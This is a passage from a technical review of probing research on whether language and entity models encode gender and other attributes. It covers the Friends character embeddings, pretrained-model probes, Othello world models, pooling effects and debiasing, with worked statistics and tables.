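This is strong evidence that the models can't identify characters from such sentences, but very weak evidence about gender. If half of the 66 characters are women, a model with perfect information about gender and nothing else could narrow the choice to 33 characters and would be right 3% of the time, or seven times in 231. The models may also have failed because they couldn't form a useful query from these sentences, which are probably rare in sitcom dialogue. Aina and colleagues raised this possibility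 and ran another test without the sentences.

### Comparing characters with "woman" and "man"

This time they took the entity embeddings of EntLib and EntNet directly from the table. To get a vector for each gender in the same space, they gave the model the single word "woman" as an utterance and kept the query it computed, then did the same with "man". For each of the 93 characters, they ranked the two words by their cosine with the character's embedding, a read-out that requires no training. They repeated the test with "she" and "he".

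They tested jobs in the same way, with 24 characters and 17 possible jobs. For relatives they compared differences between embeddings. Subtracting Monica's vector from Ross's, for example, should give roughly the same direction as subtracting another sister's vector from her brother's. For each of 56 pairs, they ranked 24 relations by the average cosine between the pair's difference and those of the other pairs with that relation.

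| Model | Gender, "woman"/"man" | Gender, "she"/"he" | Job | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| EntLib | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| EntNet | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every score is slightly above its baseline. The job test, for example, has only 24 characters, so moving two of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would add more than the 0.07 by which EntLib beat the baseline.

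There is a good argument for testing gender this way, because these models also use the cosine between a query and an embedding to choose a character. Whenever "she" refers to Rachel in the training data, training moves the query for "she" and Rachel's embedding closer together. If the models had learned to resolve "she" using a feature that women's embeddings share, the read-out would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

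But the query for an isolated word may represent a gender poorly. In training, the right answer for "woman" is always one particular woman, so the query could end up near the few characters the word most often referred to, and other women might be closer to "man". A single word is also very different from the scenes the models were trained on. It has no natural speaker, so Aina and colleagues tried setting the speaker to all characters, the main characters, a random character or nobody, and reported the best result.

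Choosing the best of several results raises the score even if the embeddings contain nothing useful. If the four settings were independent and each classified 93 characters by coin toss, the best score would average about 0.55, which is EntLib's score for "woman" and "man". The settings share the same embeddings, so they are probably not independent, and the real gain from choosing would be smaller.

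The baseline of 0.50 may also be too low. Aina and colleagues don't say how many of the 93 characters are women. If 57 were men, a read-out that placed every character closer to "man" would score 0.61 without distinguishing men from women. With 93 characters, chance alone can also move a score by about 0.10 in either direction.

Finally, the test counts every character equally, and at least 87 of the 93 are minor ones. If a model encoded the gender of all six main characters perfectly but performed at chance on the rest, it would score only 0.53 on average. The paper doesn't report a separate gender score for the main characters, for whom the models had the most data.

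### What does a score of 0.61 mean?

Aina and colleagues describe all these scores as mean reciprocal ranks. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the correct value comes first in the ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the mean is taken over the test cases. With *k* possible values, random rankings score on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) / *k*

Ranking the options at random gives an expected mean reciprocal rank of 0.20 for 17 jobs and 0.16 for 24 relations, which are the baselines in the table. For two genders it gives (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, but the table has 0.50. With two values, 0.50 is the lowest possible mean reciprocal rank, and a read-out could only get it by being wrong about every character. As an accuracy, though, 0.50 is what guessing would give.

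So the gender baseline must be an accuracy or a mistake. It matters a great deal whether the models' gender scores are also accuracies. If they are mean reciprocal ranks instead, a read-out that is right for a share *p* of the characters scores *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* is twice the score minus 1.

| Model and words | Reported score | Accuracy if the score is an accuracy | Accuracy if the score is a mean reciprocal rank |
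|---|---|---|---|
| EntLib, "woman"/"man" | 0.55 | 55% | 10% |
| EntLib, "she"/"he" | 0.58 | 58% | 16% |
| EntNet, "she"/"he" | 0.56 | 56% | 12% |
| EntNet, "woman"/"man" | 0.61 | 61% | 22% |

If the read-out were 10% accurate on a two-way choice, swapping the two answers would make it right for 90% of the characters. At 22%, swapping would give 78%. In either case, the embeddings would separate women from men quite well, with the direction reversed, and it would be wrong to say that the models had failed to encode gender.

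The first reading is much more plausible. Aina and colleagues say that the models did slightly better than chance, and they reported the best speaker setting. If that setting were only 10% accurate, the others would have been even worse, and the reversal would have to occur in both models and with both pairs of words. It is hard to see what could cause that. Still, someone could have computed the models' scores as reciprocal ranks and then entered 0.50 by hand as the obvious baseline for two options. The paper doesn't settle the matter, but Aina and colleagues released their code, and running it or just counting the correctly classified characters should settle it.

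### Why not train a probe?

A trained probe would have avoided the dependence on "woman" and "man", but Aina and colleagues didn't train one. Doing so would have been difficult with their data, because a linear probe can fit any labelling of 93 characters when each has 150 coordinates.

To see why, give every woman the target value 1 and every man −1, and ask for weights and an offset that hit all the targets exactly:

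**w**·**h**ᵢ + b = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, 93

These are 93 linear equations with 151 unknowns (150 weights and one offset). They always have a solution if no embedding is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Embeddings that start from random numbers almost certainly meet this condition, and training is unlikely to change that. The argument doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it applies equally to gender, a coin toss per character, or any of the other roughly 10²⁸ ways to divide 93 characters into two groups.

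The probe could therefore be tested only on held-out characters, where having more coordinates than training characters causes a different problem. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the training characters perfectly, and most of them rely on accidental differences between those characters. Suppose that women's and men's embeddings differ on average along one direction and vary randomly and equally in all 150 directions, and that the best possible probe would classify 69% of new characters correctly. A simple probe that uses the difference between the average embeddings of women and men, computed from 74 characters, would classify only about 57% correctly. That result would look much like the one Aina and colleagues reported, even though the embeddings contained a good deal more information about gender. If the best possible accuracy were 84%, the same probe would reach about 72%, which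 would be easier to notice.

So a trained probe could have detected a strong pattern but would probably have missed a moderate one. It would still have been worth trying, because the country probes of Gupta and colleagues succeeded even though they too had more coordinates than examples. Their word2vec vectors, however, came from far more text than two seasons of a sitcom.

### Relying on the speaker

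Aina and colleagues consider it a robust finding that models trained on these data "do not learn or use entity information". They qualify this with "at least as recoverable from language cues", which matters because both tests gave the models words and compared the resulting queries with the embeddings. In the paper's abstract, they claim more broadly that the models don't really build entity representations.

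They attribute the result to the models relying heavily on speaker information and making poor use of the surrounding text. All three models did best on first-person pronouns and worst on third-person mentions and common nouns. The analysis of where the improvement came from also supports this explanation, so it doesn't depend on the gender scores. However, leaving out some of the first-person mentions in training didn't improve results on the other mentions, so the number of first-person mentions can't be the whole problem.

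The shortage of data may matter more. A minor character with a dozen mentions is often "I" or "you" in several of them, and perhaps "she" or "mom" in only a few. The embeddings also don't have to contain gender for a model to resolve "she". If someone has just said "Rachel", the network may get the gender from that name's word vector. Counting how often the models resolve "she" to a man could show whether they use gender at all, but Aina and colleagues don't report this.

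Their evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The models became better at linking mentions to minor characters without needing to store much about those characters, and a comparison with gendered words, which involved no training, found little or no gender in the character embeddings. The embeddings may still contain information about gender and, strictly speaking, must contain some if every character has a different vector. The result also doesn't extend to character embeddings in general. Holgate and Erk (2021), in *Politeness, you simpleton!” retorted [MASK]*, learned embeddings for characters in novels and found that they encoded considerable information about the characters' traits.

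Aina and colleagues suggested that pre-training on ordinary text might help the models use context. Three of them tested this in *Challenges in including extra-linguistic context in pre-trained language models* (Sorodoc, Aina and Boleda, 2022), replacing the recurrent network with BERT and keeping the table of embeddings. Macro F1 on all characters was 51.4, slightly above EntLib's 49.6, but accuracy fell from 77.6 to 70.5. The new model was worse at "I" and "you" because it added the speaker's vector only after BERT had processed the text. It was better at third-person pronouns such as "she", even though the entity embeddings, where Aina and colleagues had looked for gender, improved only marginally.

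## Do pretrained language models encode gender and other attributes?

Since 2019, researchers have mostly probed pretrained models, which learn from large collections of text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. Trained probes can predict many attributes, including gender, from these models' representations, often with high accuracy. But in many experiments the input text reveals the attribute, as when a biography calls someone "she", so high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stored anything about the person.

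### Two studies from 2020

The first studies to follow Aina and colleagues used models that are now outdated. *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) tested whether language models link a pronoun to the person or thing it refers to. It compared a recurrent network of 126 million parameters with a transformer of 151 million, both trained on the same text to predict the next word.

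The probe received the last-layer vectors of a pronoun and the 60 tokens before it, and had to pick a token that refers to the same entity. It was trained on 4,949 pronouns, mostly from news texts. A simple rule that picks the nearest earlier token with the same form as the pronoun was right 61.3% of the time. The probe was right 64.8% of the time on the recurrent network and 75.9% on the transformer.

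Sorodoc and colleagues also tried an untrained read-out that picked the token whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the pronoun's. It scored 41.7% on the recurrent network and 48.5% on the transformer, well below the simple rule. Someone who had run only this read-out, which resembles the one in the *Friends* study, would have reported a failure, even though a small trained probe recovers much more from the same vectors.

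The tokens the probe picked mostly agreed with the pronoun in gender and number. Its accuracy on the transformer was 81.8% when no pronoun in the window referred to another entity, but 48.6% when a nearby pronoun of the same gender referred to someone else. Picking a pronoun at random would have been right only 15.7% of the time in these harder cases, so the probe could tell some people of the same gender apart. Gender agreement itself is weaker evidence about entities, because a model can match "she" with "her" using the gender of the two words, without knowing the gender of any particular woman.

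Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, ran the same 22 tests on eight kinds of entity embedding. None of the tests covered gender, but one of the eight models closely resembled those in the *Friends* study. This model was a recurrent network that learned a 300-number vector for each entity while linking mentions in Wikipedia to the right entries. The table compares it with three of the others. The convolutional network (CNN) learned the same linking task but computed its embeddings from each entity's name and the first 500 words of its Wikipedia article. The BERT embedding is an average over the first 512 words of the article.

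| Embedding | Type of entity (20 classes) | Century of birth (5) | Decade of birth (20) | Which of two entities has ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Recurrent network | 6.0 | 21.4 | 5.7 | 95.6 |
| CNN | 91.4 | 65.5 | 20.3 | 81.7 |
| Wikipedia2Vec | 94.8 | 89.4 | 37.4 | 87.3 |
| BERT-large | 97.9 | 91.7 | 48.8 | 92.7 |

The scores are F-scores in percent from logistic regression probes. The recurrent embeddings did barely better than guessing at predicting an entity's type, such as place or species. Runge and Hovy compared this result to that of Aina and colleagues. A shortage of examples can't explain the low score, since the probe had 500 training entities for each of the 20 types, and the same number was enough for the other embeddings.

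Yet the recurrent embeddings were useful for linking. When Runge and Hovy initialized a new recurrent linking system with them, its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.8% on one standard dataset and from 49.2% to 74.0% on another. The last column of the table suggests that the embeddings encoded popularity. During training, the network had to distinguish the right entity from one drawn at random from all of Wikipedia. Popularity alone would have been a good clue, because popular entities are often the right answer and rarely the random one. Runge and Hovy suggested that information about words may have stayed in the recurrent layers without reaching the embeddings.

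The high scores in the table also need careful interpretation. A Wikipedia article often gives the person's year of birth, so the probe may only be recovering a year that was in BERT's input. Another test used probes to predict which of two places was larger. BERT-large scored 76.1% on random pairs but 70.8% when both places were of the same type, because the types alone can be enough to answer a random pair, such as a country and a village.

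### Places, dates and nationality

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the vector at the last token of each name, to predict facts that the names mostly don't reveal. The scores below are R² on held-out names, so a probe that always predicted the average would score about 0.

| Names | Attribute | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
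|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Most of these attributes are easy to decode. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors reached at most 0.57 on the same historical figures. Some of Llama's score will come from the names themselves, since "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval, but word vectors can capture such clues too.

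A probe can produce a good map even if the model encodes only which country a place is in, not its coordinates, because the probe can learn each country's average location from the training labels and put every place there. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one whole country at a time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, which is 0.5 for random predictions. In the 70B model, holding out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. For years of death, holding out whole centuries raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

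The New York probe came closest to failing. With a whole borough held out, its error in the 70B model was 0.433, not far from random. A probe with a hidden layer did no better than the linear one on the ordinary split (an R² of 0.312), so the low score is probably not due to the probe being linear. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score because most of the places are obscure. The list includes schools, churches and public housing, whereas they had filtered the worldwide list by Wikipedia page views.

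That explanation is reasonable, but the city also differs from the world in size. Its places all lie within a few dozen kilometres of each other, so an error of ten kilometres, which would hardly matter on a world map, greatly lowers the R². Separating the two explanations would require comparing obscure and famous places within the same city. Gurnee and Tegmark also suspect that the Llama models did much better than the Pythia models because they were trained on more text (two trillion tokens against 300 billion), but the two families also differ in other ways.

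*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) probed Llama-2 7B again with the same places and release dates, looking for more complicated encodings. A linear probe for dates fits one direction along which the year increases. The newer method fits several smooth functions of the date that can each be predicted by a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, so it can also find dates arranged along a curve.

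*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) points out that probing research has paid much less attention to social attributes such as nationality. The study examines whether a model's hidden states encode nationality while it writes academic text in the role of someone from a particular country. A successful probe would show that the model keeps track of its assigned role, but not that it has stored the nationality of any real person.

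### The gender of authors and users

A probe that predicts an attribute of a text's author usually has no name to use, so it has to rely on how the author writes. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) averaged each text's last-layer vectors from RoBERTa and DeBERTa and trained a two-layer probe to predict the author's gender or age. With the large RoBERTa, the F-score for gender was 80.7 on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57.3 on posts by members of the US Congress.

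The paper's main text gives no chance level. If the F-score is an average over both genders, guessing would score a little under 50 on either set, so the Congress result is weak but probably not a complete failure. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the difference to politicians' more formal writing, which reflects their gender less. If they are right, the low score comes mainly from the posts, and a better model might not help much.

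More training text did help. Lauscher and colleagues compared RoBERTa-style models trained on between one million and 30 billion words. Each tenfold increase up to one billion words raised the average F-score by at most 2.6 points, and the last by only 0.3. Going from one billion to 30 billion words added 8.6 points, much more than the earlier gains would suggest, even for a thirtyfold increase. A researcher who stopped at one billion words might have concluded that the models had learned all they could about a text's author.

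In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 represents attributes of the person it is talking to. They had no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they asked language models to write some, with instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". They then appended an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and probed the vector at its last token. At the best layers, the probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 on held-out conversations.

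*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this was possible without the chatbot. It fitted classifiers to counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences in the conversations.

| Attribute of the user | Probe on the chatbot | Classifier on the wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The wording alone predicts every attribute almost as well as the chatbot's internal vectors do. For gender, the probe achieved only 27% of the possible improvement over the wording baseline, and for education it fell below the baseline. The probe's accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that it wasn't simply picking up the raw text, but deeper layers can also make clues in the wording easier to read. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the accuracies can't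 establish that the chatbot has a model of its user. It may still have one, and Chen and colleagues have other evidence for it, since they could change the chatbot's answers by shifting its vectors along the directions their probes had found.

Probes are less accurate on real users than on invented ones. Chen and colleagues had 19 people talk to the chatbot and compared the probes' predictions with what the participants reported about themselves. After six turns, the predictions were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but the sample is too small to draw much from this difference.

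Later work has used real conversations on a larger scale. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama models with two collections of conversations, and the probes beat the baselines only in some of the later layers. The study also had another model, Kimi, guess the users' attributes from the conversations. On gender, Kimi reached an F-score of 58.6, against 49.8 for always naming the most common group. On age, it scored 50.5, slightly below the 52.8 for always naming the most common group. Since a capable model could infer so little from reading the conversations, weak probe results on the same data are unsurprising.

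A user may not have revealed the attribute being probed, but a probe with only two gender classes still classifies every user as a man or a woman. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) deals with this by adding a "no information" class to its probes for users who introduce themselves without mentioning anything demographic.

Even when the text contains a clear clue, how well a probe can read it depends on how the researcher collects the vectors. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed a three-billion-parameter Llama model on messages signed with a woman's or a man's name. The probe predicted the name's gender with an accuracy of 0.717 at the best layer and 0.61 to 0.68 at most others. Whether the message was in a style associated with women or with men was much easier to predict. But the probe used the average of all the vectors in the text. Style affects many words, while the name at the end contributes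 only a few tokens to the average, so the model might still encode the name's gender clearly at the name itself.

### Gender from layer to layer

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured gender information across the layers of several encoder models, including two sizes of BERT. They used 396,347 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and occupation. Their probe measures description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. They report the result as compression, where a value of 23 means the vectors reduce the number of bits to about a twenty-third. The formula printed in the paper is the inverse of this ratio, but they treat larger values as more gender information throughout. As a baseline, they ran the same test on networks with random weights.

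In all the models, gender became harder to read over the earlier layers and then easier again, with compression highest at the last layer. At the low point, compression was clearly higher for the random networks than for the trained ones. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this as the models first suppressing gender and later reintroducing it.

Pronouns may offer a simpler explanation. Biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and a random network passes some trace of each word to its later layers, where a probe can find it. A trained network replaces some of these traces with other information about the sentence. At its last layer, BERT has to predict hidden words, including pronouns, which would make gender easy to read again. This would also explain why compression is so high. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count any gender information well above the random baseline as bias, but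 a model that encodes the word "she" in a biography isn't biased in the usual sense.

They also write that larger models tend to store more gender information, but their figures for the last layer don't support this. Compression there was 23.47 in the smaller BERT and 23.08 in the larger one.

Most attempts to remove bias left gender readable. The most effective was counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the gendered words in the training text. Training the larger BERT this way from the start lowered compression at the last layer from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying the method to a finished model lowered it only to 20.34. Even at 11.98, the labels take only a twelfth of the original bits, so a probe could still read gender easily. Additional dropout, applied to the smaller BERT after training, raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63.

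Fine-tuning the models to predict people's occupations had a larger effect than most methods designed to remove bias. Compression fell substantially, especially in the last layers, and often ended up below that of random networks fine-tuned on the same task. Lauscher and colleagues had similarly found that, in RoBERTa models fine-tuned for tasks such as judging sentiment, probes for the author's gender did worse on some of the data, mostly in the last five to ten layers. A probe that fails on the last layer of a fine-tuned model may therefore succeed on an earlier layer or on the original model.

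The pattern in encoders may not hold for current chat models. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) looked for individual neurons related to gender in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and found most of them in the first few layers, with a small rise towards the end. But it didn't use trained probes, and a layer with few such neurons can still carry gender information computed in earlier layers.

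### An experiment where the answer was known

In all these studies, nobody knows how much gender information the vectors contain, so a low score is ambiguous. Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the language themselves. They used a program to generate 10,000 sentences in a simplified French where every noun was masculine or feminine. Some nouns appeared with words that show their gender, such as *une* (the feminine "a"). Others appeared only with words like *leur* ("their"), which go with both genders. They trained a small transformer on these sentences, then trained a probe on its last layer and tested it on nouns that were not in the probe's training data.

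| Noun's contexts when the transformer was trained | Test sentence hides the gender | Test sentence shows the gender |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the gender | 50.4% | 95.8% |
| Showed the gender | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The probe that scored 50.4% failed because the transformer had never received any information about the gender of these nouns, and the test sentence didn't supply any. The other three results make this explanation convincing, because they show that the method works when the information is available. The 99.3% result also shows that the transformer stored the gender of individual nouns, since the test sentences gave no hint of it.

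With this set-up, Conti and Wisniewski could test the effect of frequency directly, which was not possible with the New York data. In sentences that hide the gender, the probe was right for 73.9% of the rarest quarter of nouns and 77.3% of the most common quarter. In sentences that show it, accuracy was about 98% for all four quarters. Frequency therefore mattered only when the model had to rely on what it had learned earlier, and even then the effect was small. The difference could be larger in natural text, where some names occur millions of times and others once.

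The consistency of the evidence had a clearer effect. Some nouns, like *artiste*, can refer to a man or a woman. When such a noun was feminine in 75% of the training sentences that showed a gender, the probe classified it as feminine in 61% of the test sentences that didn't, so the tendency was present but not exaggerated.

In their last experiment, Conti and Wisniewski varied the share of feminine nouns in the training text from 50% down to 10% and trained 20 models for each share. They then probed nouns whose gender the text had never shown. The probe classified most of these nouns as masculine for some models and as feminine for others, with little relation to the share of feminine nouns in the text. A probe can therefore assign most entities the same gender even when their vectors contain no gender information.

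### Comparison with the characters of *Friends*

The failure of Runge and Hovy's recurrent embeddings is the most relevant of these results to the 2019 study. Like the model in that study, their network learned a table of vectors by linking mentions, but it had 93.8 million training examples instead of about 13,000, and they tested the vectors with a trained probe. The vectors still contained almost no readable information about the type of entity. This makes it more plausible that the 2019 character embeddings contained little about gender, and that a better probe or more dialogue alone would not have changed the result. The parallel isn't exact, because links in Wikipedia are mostly names and descriptions, and gender is less useful for resolving those than for resolving pronouns like "she".

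The results of Sorodoc and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their cosine read-out missed much of what a trained probe could find. However, they applied it to hidden states, which have to encode everything relevant to the next word, whereas Aina and colleagues compared vectors that their models had learned to match by cosine.

The successes with large pretrained models are less relevant to the *Friends* models than they may seem, because in nearly all of them the probe read a vector that the model had computed from a text. The equivalent in the *Friends* models would be the hidden state at a mention such as "she", which the gender test didn't cover. A minor character with a dozen mentions is also more like a little-known entity, such as a New York school, than a famous one, such as Cleopatra.

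Conti and Wisniewski's transformer learned the gender of its nouns from only 10,000 sentences, so a small amount of text doesn't make the task impossible, but the text has to contain the information. In English dialogue, "I" and "you" don't indicate gender. A character mentioned only with these words in the training scenes is like a noun that only ever follows *leur*, and no probe could do better than chance on such characters. One could count how many of the 93 characters this applies to, and score the read-out again on those whom somebody calls "she", "he", "mom" or by a first name.

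## How can a probe fail when the information is present?

If the training text never reveals a character's gender, a probe on that character's vector fails because the vector contains no information about gender. But probes also fail on vectors that do contain the attribute. The causes include how the network stores the attribute and the researcher's choice of labels, vectors and test data. In most of the documented cases, someone later succeeded with a different probe on the same network.

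### Gender as the product of two signs

Suppose a dialogue model computes two numbers whenever a speaker mentions a character. The first is 1 if the speaker is a woman and −1 if the speaker is a man. The second is 1 if the character has the same gender as the speaker and −1 if not. The character is female if the two numbers have the same sign and male otherwise.

| Speaker | Character's gender compared with the speaker's | Vector | Product | Character |
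|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | same | (1, 1) | 1 | woman |
| man | different | (−1, −1) | 1 | woman |
| woman | different | (1, −1) | −1 | man |
| man | same | (−1, 1) | −1 | man |

Suppose all four cases are equally common. A linear probe gives the two kinds of women the scores w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, which average b. It gives the two kinds of men w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, which also average b, so no choice of weights gives women a higher average score than men. Logistic regression does best by setting the weights and the offset to zero, which makes P(woman) equal to 0.5 for every mention. Its accuracy is 50%, its AUC is 0.5, and more data wouldn't help.

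A straight line can do somewhat better than this. The rule "woman if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" correctly classifies the women at (1, 1) and all the men, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression does not produce this rule because doing so would require giving the women at (−1, −1) a very low probability of being women.

If the researcher adds the product h₁h₂ as a third coordinate, a linear probe can use that coordinate alone and score 100%. A probe with a hidden layer can compute an equivalent feature without this addition. One hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂, the other computes −h₁ − h₂, and each replaces negative results with zero. The sum of their outputs is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man.

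In practice, nobody knows which coordinates to multiply. BERT's 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, so including every product would give the probe far more input features than most studies have people. The practical check is to also run a probe with a small hidden layer on the same vectors and split.

The researcher can also fix the example by labeling each character as "same gender as the speaker" or "different gender" instead of "woman" or "man". A linear probe can then read the second coordinate perfectly.

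### The wrong labels

Relabelling also made linear probes work on the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% before.

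Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty, to test whether the network represented the board. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%. On a network with random weights, it was 26.7% at the best layer, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

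In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Since the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A disc's colour therefore depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, just as a character's gender depends on the two signs in the invented example.

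| Probe | Labels | Study | Error at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | Li and colleagues | 20.4% |
| Hidden layer | black, white, empty | Li and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% |
| Hidden layer | black, white, empty | Nanda and colleagues | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | Nanda and colleagues | 0.4% |

The two studies report somewhat different errors for the linear colour probe, but both are far above 0.4%. Both are close to the error a probe would have without any information about colour. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, so 47% of the squares have a disc. A probe that perfectly separated empty squares from occupied ones, but guessed the colour of every disc, would have an error of 23.5%. Its accuracy of 76.5% might look like a partial success, even though it had failed completely on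 colour.

The rules of the game suggest labelling each disc as the player's or the opponent's rather than by colour, because a player has to know which discs are the opponent's to find a legal move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same reason for relabelling the discs, and reports that a linear probe with these labels succeeds even on a network with a single layer.

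Li and colleagues were right that the information was there. Their larger probe could compute a disc's colour from whose disc it was and whose turn it was. They also changed the network's vectors until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the vectors. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors with unchanged vectors, 0.12 with the original method, and 0.10 with the added direction.

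A researcher who suspects this problem can fit a separate probe for each value of the second factor. On positions where it is always black's turn, "mine" and "black" are the same label, so a linear colour probe should succeed. In the dialogue example, the researcher would fit one probe to mentions by women and another to mentions by men. Each probe would need only the second coordinate, and their weights on it would have opposite signs.

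The character embeddings in the *Friends* study can't encode gender relative to the speaker, because a character's embedding is the same whoever is talking. The gender test didn't cover the hidden states, which could encode gender this way.

### The wrong layer or token

The accuracy of the Othello probes also depended on where in the network they were applied. The hidden-layer probe of Li and colleagues had an error of 11.3% after the first layer, 1.7% after the seventh and 4.6% after the eighth, so testing only the last layer would have given nearly three times the minimum error. Accuracy can also vary greatly within a layer. When Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, its accuracy was 76.8% on the vectors entering the first layer and 98.9% just after that layer's attention block, which had brought in the earlier moves from other positions.

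The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. A name's gender may be easy to read at the name itself but nearly impossible to read from an average over the whole text. Suppose that, along the direction that best separates the two groups, women's names have a mean of 1 and men's names a mean of −1, and that the values in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on the name token is then right 98% of the time.

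Now average that token with 99 others that contain nothing about gender but vary by the same amount. The name contributes one hundredth of the average, so the gap between women and men shrinks from 2 to 0.02. The random variation shrinks as well, but only by a factor of √100 = 10, to a standard deviation of 0.05. The probe's accuracy is

Φ(2/√*n*)

where *n* is the number of tokens and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. For 10 tokens this gives 74%, and for 100 tokens 58%.

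This calculation assumes that the tokens vary independently. If they vary together, for instance because they all reflect the topic of the text, averaging cancels less of the variation and the probe does worse. Pronouns and other gendered words help the probe because they add information about gender to the average. Dilution probably contributed to the low gender scores in *It's How You Ask*, which averaged over whole messages.

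Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of pooling directly in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*. They studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian, where the speaker's gender can change the words. In French, for example, "I was born" is *je suis née* for a woman and *je suis né* for a man. The speech part of such a system turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, and they compared four ways of reading the speaker's gender from these vectors. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives F-scores in percent.

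| Probe | Seamless | ZeroSwot | Encoder-decoder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of each coordinate | 61.4 | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| Average of all vectors | 62.2 | 76.4 | 90.1 |
| Best of five single positions | 71.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 |
| Learned weighting of positions | 75.5 | 89.6 | 92.2 |

The first three are logistic regressions. The fourth compares every position with a learned vector, weights each position by how well it matches, and classifies the weighted average. On ZeroSwot, changing the pooling turns an apparent near failure into a clear success.

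Part of the fourth probe's advantage may come from its extra parameters, which let it transform the vectors before averaging them. But that can't explain why, on Seamless, a logistic regression on one position beat a logistic regression on the average of all positions. The best of the five positions was always the first, and the learned weights were also concentrated near the beginning. Averaging over a long recording would dilute information stored there.

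Seamless and ZeroSwot each contain an adapter, which compresses the speech vectors and converts them into a form that the translation part can process. After the adapter, the learned-weighting probe's F-score fell from 75.5 to 59.8 for Seamless and from 89.6 to 59.6 for ZeroSwot. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the adapters remove much of the gender information. Researchers who probed only after the adapter would have found little sign of gender, even though both systems encode it clearly before that point.

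### Removing only one direction

Sometimes researchers make a probe fail on purpose, to remove gender associations from a model. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to do this for word vectors. They computed a gender direction **g** of length 1 from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". They then subtracted from every word that isn't inherently gendered the part of its vector that lies along **g**:

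**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**g**)**g**

Afterwards **h**′·**g** is zero for all these words. An untrained read-out along **g** can no longer distinguish "nurse" from "captain".

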